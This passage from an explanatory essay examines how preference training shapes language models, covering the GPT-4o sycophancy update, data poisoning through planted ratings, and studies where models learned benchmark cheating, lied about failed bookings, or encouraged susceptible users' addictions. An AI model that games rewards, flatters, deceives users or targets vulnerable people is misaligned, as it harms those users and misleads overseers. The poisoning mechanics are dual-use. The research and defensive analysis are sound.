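In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this sort of shift in GPT-2. They located vectors that promote toxic words, then tuned the model with DPO to make it less toxic. The tuning left those vectors almost unchanged. The model learned an offset, spread over many layers, that kept the hidden vector out of the region where the toxic vectors become active. When the researchers made a few of the toxic vectors easier to activate, the toxicity returned.

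*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) found this explanation incomplete. Switching off the most toxic neurons did not reproduce the full effect of DPO, and much of the reduction in toxicity came from smaller changes in other groups of neurons. Both results are compatible with a shift along a single direction, because many neurons can each contribute a little to it. Such a shift may be hard to find by looking for a few responsible neurons, even if it is simple to describe as a direction.

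A related idea is that tuning makes a low-rank change to the weights. A change of rank 8 to a layer's weight matrix can respond to only eight independent directions in the layer's input, however large the matrix is. In the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues imposed this limit by freezing the original weights and training add-ons of rank 8, which had 4.4 million adjustable numbers in a model with about half a billion. The model still learned to copy hints almost perfectly. Without the limit, training might not have produced such a simple change, although the way shared differences between answers add up gives some reason to expect that it would.

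Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also affect how a model responds to unrelated prompts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong biases in the activations of models trained this way. They could tell from the biases what the training had been about, and could use them to steer a model's answers to neutral prompts. The study covers fine-tuning in general, so it supports the idea of a shared shift but doesn't show that preference tuning produces one.

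### Wide spread and narrow spread

Training a model in one habit can give it others that never appeared in the training data. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Owain Evans and others in which a model learned to call birds by their nineteenth-century names. It then behaved like a nineteenth-century person in other ways too, asserting for instance that a woman's place is in the home. In another experiment, training on insecure code led a model to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

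Selection among the training answers can't explain why the first model's opinions changed, because a list of bird names contains no opinions about women and so nothing for the reported trait to correlate with. A shared feature, something like "text from the nineteenth century", explains the change easily. However, both experiments trained the models on written answers rather than judgements.

Rewards can also change a model's behavior well beyond the subject it was trained on. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the trained model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health scenarios alone also improved results on other subjects.

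Some habits affect far fewer prompts than a uniform shift would. Astral Codex Ten also reports on an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model learned to cheat on benchmarks, often enthusiastically. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and the setting made the grader clearly visible.

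The habit in that model seems to have depended on a feature for "this is a graded task". Many prompts can share such a feature, so the result is consistent with the account based on shared features, though it rules out the simplest version. How far a habit spreads depends on which feature training attached it to. That feature is hard to identify from the rewarded answers alone, because "write playfully when the prompt says Nerdy" and "write playfully" lead to the same rewarded answers.

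### Choosing pairs by their internal features

If preferences act through internal features, those features should help identify the judgements that matter most. *SAFER* tested this on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs that were mostly about safety. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations and looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how relevant these were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. They used those 32 to choose a small number of pairs, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models on the altered data.

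The table gives the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Before any flipping, the smaller model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on ordinary chat, and the larger one scored 94.9 and 89.1.

| Reward model | Basis for choosing pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
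| 1B | Reward scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 1B | Internal features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 3B | Random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 3B | Reward scores | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 3B | Internal features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 pairs chosen using the features, or half a per cent of this dataset, lowered the safety score by 8 or 9 points. Flipping ten times as many at random lowered it by 1 point at most. Flipping pairs chosen by reward scores also damaged safety, but it ruined the chat score too. When the features were used, chat scores barely fell and sometimes rose.

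The quality of the features mattered most when there were few flips. At 0.5 per cent, an autoencoder trained only on general text was much less effective than one adapted to safety data, and the smaller model still scored 91.1 on safety. At 5 per cent, the two were almost equally effective, with safety scores of 73.8 for the general autoencoder and 71.8 for the adapted one.

The features were less useful for cleaning data. When the researchers removed the 4 per cent of pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety, the score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger. When they removed various amounts of pairs at random, the smaller model's score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0, so a gain of about two points is not much more than chance could produce.

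These results show that internal features are a good guide to which judgements matter, but they are weaker evidence that training works by shifting those features. The selected pairs had an especially clear contrast between safe and unsafe answers, and such pairs might be the most informative for any learner, however it works internally. To test the mechanism, the researchers would have had to check whether the 32 features behaved differently in the retrained models, or whether switching them off removed the effect. The experiments also tested only the reward models, so they don't show what a language model trained against them would write.

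### How to tell the explanations apart

The two accounts can both be right. Selection explains why goblins increased, since answers that contained them earned more reward, while the prompts on which they increased depended on shared features. The Price equation holds for any set of prompts, but it doesn't explain where its weights come from on prompts without a reward. In a network, they come from the parameters that prompts share, through the gradient overlap described earlier.

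Redwood Research's behavioral selection model combines the two. In it, selection acts on "cognitive patterns" rather than on answers. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the language model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and some patterns are more likely than others from the start. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes this as a better way to describe language models, because it may correspond more closely to what training does. On this view, goblins spread because the same computation produced them with and without the Nerdy prompt. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has identified the computation.

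The accounts differ more clearly when each has to work alone. If selection by reward worked without any sharing between prompts, a habit would stay where the reward applied until someone reused the answers as training data. OpenAI's measurements count against this, because mentions of goblins without the Nerdy prompt were already rising while the model was still training on the Nerdy reward. The evidence isn't decisive, since OpenAI gave no details of what else was in that training. A shared shift without selection can't explain why the shift went toward goblins rather than another word.

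An experiment could settle most of this with a model small enough to retrain many times. Researchers would reward one creature word under one personality prompt, never train on the model's answers, and measure how often that word and several related ones appeared under other prompts. If the related words became more common even though they had no effect on the reward, a shared feature would be the likely reason. The researchers could then find the direction in which training had moved the hidden vectors and subtract it while the model was writing. If the habit disappeared under all prompts, a single change had produced it, but if it disappeared only under the rewarded prompt, it had a separate cause under the others. Researchers can't settle the question from OpenAI's own repair, because the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data in the same period.

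The same experiment could vary the number of rewarded answers, which neither OpenAI nor Soubki and colleagues did. The two accounts imply very different numbers, because if prompts share no features, each needs its own feedback. The lookup table received about 2,000 scored answers for each of its 512 prompts, about a million in all, and 200 judgements could have affected at most 200 of those prompts. The language model in the hint experiment received 12,800 scored answers, and it copied hints on 512 questions for which it had received no feedback. The comparison is rough because the tasks had little in common, but it suggests that sparse feedback can have wide effects only because prompts share features.

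## Whether feedback from many people averages out

A few planted ratings would matter little if everyone else's ratings reliably cancelled them. The case for expecting this rests on four premises: each person contributes very little; people's errors and malice are independent, so they cancel out; a group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the ratings; and testing before release will reveal anything harmful that still gets through.

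### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging reduces random error. If $n$ people judge the same answer and their errors are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With a hundred judgements, the standard deviation of the error is a tenth of what it is with one.

A reward model can average over many people's judgements even when each pair of answers gets only one, because it learns from many similar pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on different selections of these judgements and tested them on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Without this training, a reward model picked the better answer 66.8 per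 cent of the time. Training on unanimous judgements raised this to 70.9 per cent, and training on one randomly chosen judgement per pair raised it to 71.0, so ordinary disagreement did no visible harm. However, the random selection contained more pairs, since it kept those on which the annotators disagreed, and the extra data may have made up for noisier labels.

The calculation changes when errors are correlated. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

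$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho\right]$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many people take part. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand raters are as informative as 91 independent ones, and a million are as informative as 100.

A bias that most people share is even harder to remove, because the average converges on it. Collecting more ratings reduces random error, which makes the bias easier for a reward model to learn. In an invented example, users give a thumbs-up to 52 per cent of flattering answers and 50 per cent of equally good plain ones. With a hundred ratings of each, the difference would be too small to detect. With a million of each, it would be 28 times its standard error, and a reward model trained on the data would learn it.

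### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added clicks from ChatGPT users to its reward signals. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what went wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

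If the users' errors had been independent, that many ratings should have cancelled them out. But OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together, the changes, including the use of feedback, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

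Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and three new signals each score it 0.4 points above. When the scores are added, the plain answer leads by 0.2 with two of the new signals, and the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with all three. By the formula for the best policy, at $\beta = 0.1$ a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Compared with the reference model, the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one therefore fall by a factor of about 7.4 with two new signals and rise by the same factor with three. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal the problem, because the plain answer still leads by 0.6 when only one is added.

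OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the clicks, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown. But Nie and colleagues at Meta found similar problems in feedback from Meta's users. They trained models to predict what users would do, such as click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. People tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and pleasantries are common, so rewarding thumbs-ups encouraged flattery. People also tended to ignore clarifying questions and click only when the final answer arrived, which made the prediction model favour long answers over useful questions. Many users share these habits, so collecting more clicks wouldn't cancel them out.

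A related weakness is widespread in released models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families. Models that had only been through pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The cause therefore seems to lie in the later training, but that training also includes supervised fine-tuning on written answers, so human ratings may not be responsible.

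The best argument for aggregated feedback is that a developer can check clicks against a second source of judgement with different errors. OpenAI's main signal apparently provided such a check before the update, and OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators and judged the models of user behaviour unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. They used predictions of thumbs-ups and continuation only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning. This approach works as long as the two sources' errors differ, but annotators can like flattery too.

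### How 2 per cent of users can steer a model

A few people's ratings can dominate a topic that hardly anyone else rates, as the financial-news experiments suggested. The same can happen with a small group of users if the model can distinguish them from everyone else.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it in rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the model on these labels with KTO.

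Some users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking. Others tried to book tickets through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. When all the users rewarded harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged addictions, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The listed settings sample 160 conversations per environment in each round, which yields only about ten thumbs-ups and ten thumbs-downs for each environment.

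In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users gave high ratings when the model endorsed their harmful wishes, and notes that the model could read described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group got smaller.

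Susceptible users had influence out of proportion to their numbers. Other users outnumbered them 49 to 1, but the notes in the prompt separated the two groups, so susceptible users supplied nearly all the ratings for prompts that described someone like them. Training also favours treating the groups differently, because a model that gives each group what that group rates highly earns more reward than any model that treats everyone alike.

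How the researchers chose the labels may have further increased the group's influence. Only 6.25 per cent of the conversations received a thumbs-up. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together and the susceptible 2 per cent of users gave the highest ratings, those users could have supplied up to 32 per cent of the thumbs-ups. A commercial service may have a similar problem, since the users who click are unlikely to be a random sample.

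The cue that identifies susceptible users can be arbitrary. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In another version there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation went. It gave harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

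Targeting may be harder with real users than with simulated ones, because each simulated user followed a fixed instruction about which answers to like, whereas real people are less consistent. When the conversation had only one exchange and the opening message gave only subtle hints, the model had trouble telling the groups apart, but two exchanges were enough. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users who behave somewhat like the simulated ones. That is enough to show that targeting is possible, but not how often it would occur in a real service. Training on susceptible users also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful, so the result isn't specific to one model.

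### Why general tests miss a small change

A benchmark score is also an average, so it can hide a change in a few answers as easily as it hides noise. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that gets 80 per cent right, the standard error is 0.4 points, so training would have to turn about 80 right answers wrong to lower the score by two standard errors. The benchmark probably doesn't cover a claim about one company at all. So the flat exam scores in the invented-animal experiments were no evidence that the model's answers about the animal were unchanged.

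Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers. The scores did not differ from the original model's when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Nothing in the tests resembled the notes about gullible users, so the model had no cue to behave badly.

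Tests on real users can also fail because they may measure the same thing that training has distorted. Before a launch, OpenAI gives an update to a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the model. The people who tried the April update seemed to like it. But if a reward favours flattery and a test measures approval, both contain the same error, so the test can't independently confirm that the reward worked. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

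Testing at Meta did catch a problem. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model rated the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure for the twelfth version was only 43.7 per cent. In a week-long comparison, Meta's measure of engagement depth was 2.9 per cent lower with the new version. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they set an upper limit of 65 per cent for later versions. The premise about testing held here, but the damage was broad enough to affect average engagement, and the measurements disagreed because they had different errors. A single false headline would probably not have lowered average engagement or made the measurements disagree.

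### Defences and their tests

Audits of specific behaviours avoid the problem of averages. If a model gives a planted headline in 8 per cent of its answers to the right question, an auditor who asks that question 36 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If only one user prompt in a million concerns the company in the headline, someone reading random answers would need about 37 million for the same chance. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. These changes should make another sycophantic update less likely, but they won't catch a planted headline unless someone thinks to ask about it.

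To find an unknown change, auditors need prompts like the ones that caused it. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have the training data. A developer could remove any suggested answers from the rated prompts, run the old and new models on them, and look for the largest changes. This would take a lot of computation for millions of ratings, but nobody would have to guess the planted claim.

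Limits on each account make planting a claim more work. If a service counts at most ten ratings per account, 200 ratings require 20 accounts. How much this protects the service depends on how hard accounts are to get. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines this question for crowd-rated fact-checking, such as Community Notes on the social network X. Nearly all of the expense there came from maintaining accounts, and very little from casting votes. The safeguard that the paper calls most directly relevant is correlated-rater detection, which looks for accounts that keep rating the same things in the same way. A group of accounts becomes easier to spot with each new target, so one that plants a single claim and stops would be harder to find. The comparison with chatbots is only a rough guide, because fact-checking gives each note its own score, whereas ratings of a chatbot change a model that everyone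 shares.

A service could also discard ratings when the prompt dictates the answer. This would directly affect the user-only method of Hilel and colleagues, in which every planted prompt contained the false statement. A filter might compare the probability of the answer after the user's prompt with its probability after a plain version of the question. But people also ask chatbots to translate, edit or summarise text, or to choose between options, and those prompts contain much of the answer, so a strict filter would discard a lot of honest feedback. Meta's process for selecting data is milder and removes prompts that are very similar to one another. This should reduce the number of planted prompts that repeat one claim, although the remaining ones may still make up most of the ratings on that topic.

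Another model can check conversations before training and discard the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, and it often reduced harm, but none of their versions worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. This is probably because users still rated the more indulgent of these answers higher, so the average difference between approved and rejected answers pointed in the same direction as before, only less strongly. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter didn't flag.

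They also mixed in public data meant to teach harmlessness. Even when this made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

Changing the loss is another possibility. Yang and colleagues list several methods for training on noisy or partly corrupted preferences, including one by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024). That method assumes that chance reverses each label independently with a known probability $\varepsilon$. With $\ell(t) = -\log\sigma(t)$ as the ordinary DPO loss at margin $t$, the corrected loss is

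$$\tilde\ell(t) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-t)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels, so it removes the effect of random errors as long as $\varepsilon$ is right.

Planted judgements all agree with one another, which breaks the assumption. Let $q$ be the planted share of the judgements on a topic. Ordinary DPO settles where $\sigma(t) = q$, but the corrected loss settles where

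$$\sigma(t) = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a planted share of 10 per cent counts as 0, as intended. But a share of two thirds counts as 71 per cent, and at 90 per cent or more the margin has no limit. The correction weakens a minority and strengthens a majority, and planted judgements are likely to be the majority on a topic that few other people rate. At the start of training, the correction also gives every pair 25 per cent more influence than ordinary DPO does.

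A more cautious loss, known as label smoothing, uses $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-t)$. It limits the margin to $\ln 9$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ that margin still allows the 3.5-billion-fold change in the ratio of the two answers calculated earlier. Success against random errors is therefore no reason to expect either loss to stop a small, unanimous set of planted judgements.

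Influence functions take the opposite approach, starting from a behaviour and estimating which judgements caused it. If $f$ measures the behaviour, giving training example $i$ slightly more weight changes $f$ in proportion to

$$-\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. This is the gradient overlap from before, corrected for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Planted judgements that all push the same way should appear together near the top of the list.

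But researchers can use the formula only after someone has noticed the behaviour. They can only approximate $H$ for a large model, and the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it often hasn't. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the most influential pairs differ from one model to another. Influence functions therefore look more useful for tracing a known problem in a particular model than for cleaning data before training.

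Inspecting a reward model's internal features has similar limits. In *SAFER*, GPT-4o and human judges gave identical safety ratings to more than 80 per cent of 500 sampled features, which suggests that researchers could automate much of the labelling. But the paper measured how removing suspect preference pairs affected overall safety, and a single false claim about a company may have no feature of its own.

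Even with perfect ratings, a model's style could still change in ways the ratings didn't reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward couldn't favour them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

The most relevant test of these defences is whether they can block or find a single claim planted by a few hundred ratings mixed in with many ordinary ones. That test appears to be missing for limits per account, screening of prompts that dictate the answer, noise-robust losses and influence functions. Williams and colleagues tested two other defences, filtering and adding safety data, against a narrow behaviour, and both proved unreliable.

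### Correction, personalisation and live feedback

The same sensitivity can help a developer fix mistakes. Nie and colleagues used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and found that it remained effective in a live product. Meta's characters sometimes answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected these failures, built fine-tuning examples and preference pairs from them, and added pairs to correct the reward model's bias toward English. On a set of difficult prompts, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent. This is evidence that corrections can be precise, but it doesn't show that they need little data, because the report gives no count of the examples.

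Undoing a planted change should also take little data once someone has found it. If a DPO training set contains equal numbers of opposing judgements on the same two answers, the margin settles at zero, which restores the reference model's preference. So 200 honest judgements could in principle cancel 200 planted ones. But if the planted judgements went into an earlier round and the resulting model has become the new reference model, a margin of zero preserves the planted change, and honest judgements have to be in the majority in the new data to undo it.

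Developers disagree about how directly to learn from people as they use a model. Nie and colleagues call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go much further in *OpenClaw-RL*, training a personal assistant continuously on its conversations. A separate model reads the user's next message and rates the assistant's last answer as good, bad or neutral. It also turns any useful correction in the message into a short hint. The assistant calculates how probable each token would have been if it had seen the hint, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the hint toward those values.

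In simulations with users from different professions, the assistant adapted to each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes an experiment with an earlier version, in which a simulated student wanted help with homework that didn't sound like AI. With votes and hints together, a score for matching the student's wishes rose from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight training steps. With votes alone, it reached only 0.25. With hints alone, it was also 0.25 after eight steps, but 0.72 after sixteen. The feedback was sparse, but the hints accounted for most of the improvement, and a hint can specify what to change. Adapting to one person isn't always good for others, such as the teacher who has to mark the student's homework.

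Personalisation would reduce the pressure to find a single style for everyone. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that one default can't suit 500 million people, and announced plans to offer a choice of personalities and let users give feedback that takes effect during a conversation. But developers then have to stop preferences meant for one personality or user from affecting others. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, for example, spread well beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged them.

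Stephan and colleagues (2024) developed a method called C3PO to confine a correction to its proper context. It starts from a written instruction, such as not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A language model invents prompts to which the instruction applies and others to which it doesn't, including some near misses. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{prompts where it applies}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{elsewhere}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{old}} \mid x)\big]$$

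where $y_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the answer that the model gave before the correction. The first term teaches the new behaviour, and the second rewards the model for answering as before everywhere else. If an update shifts a feature that both kinds of prompt share, the second term pushes the shift back on the prompts where it doesn't belong. Training then has to find features that distinguish emails to the boss from other messages. How well this works depends on the invented prompts, since the method can't protect a context that none of them represent.

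Confining a behaviour to one context does not in itself make it safe. The therapy chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues had also learned to do this, which was why the general tests missed the behaviour. They observe that personalisation gone wrong can be indistinguishable from a backdoor. C3PO at least begins with a sentence that an auditor can read and test, whereas a set of thumbs-ups doesn't state what the raters wanted to change.
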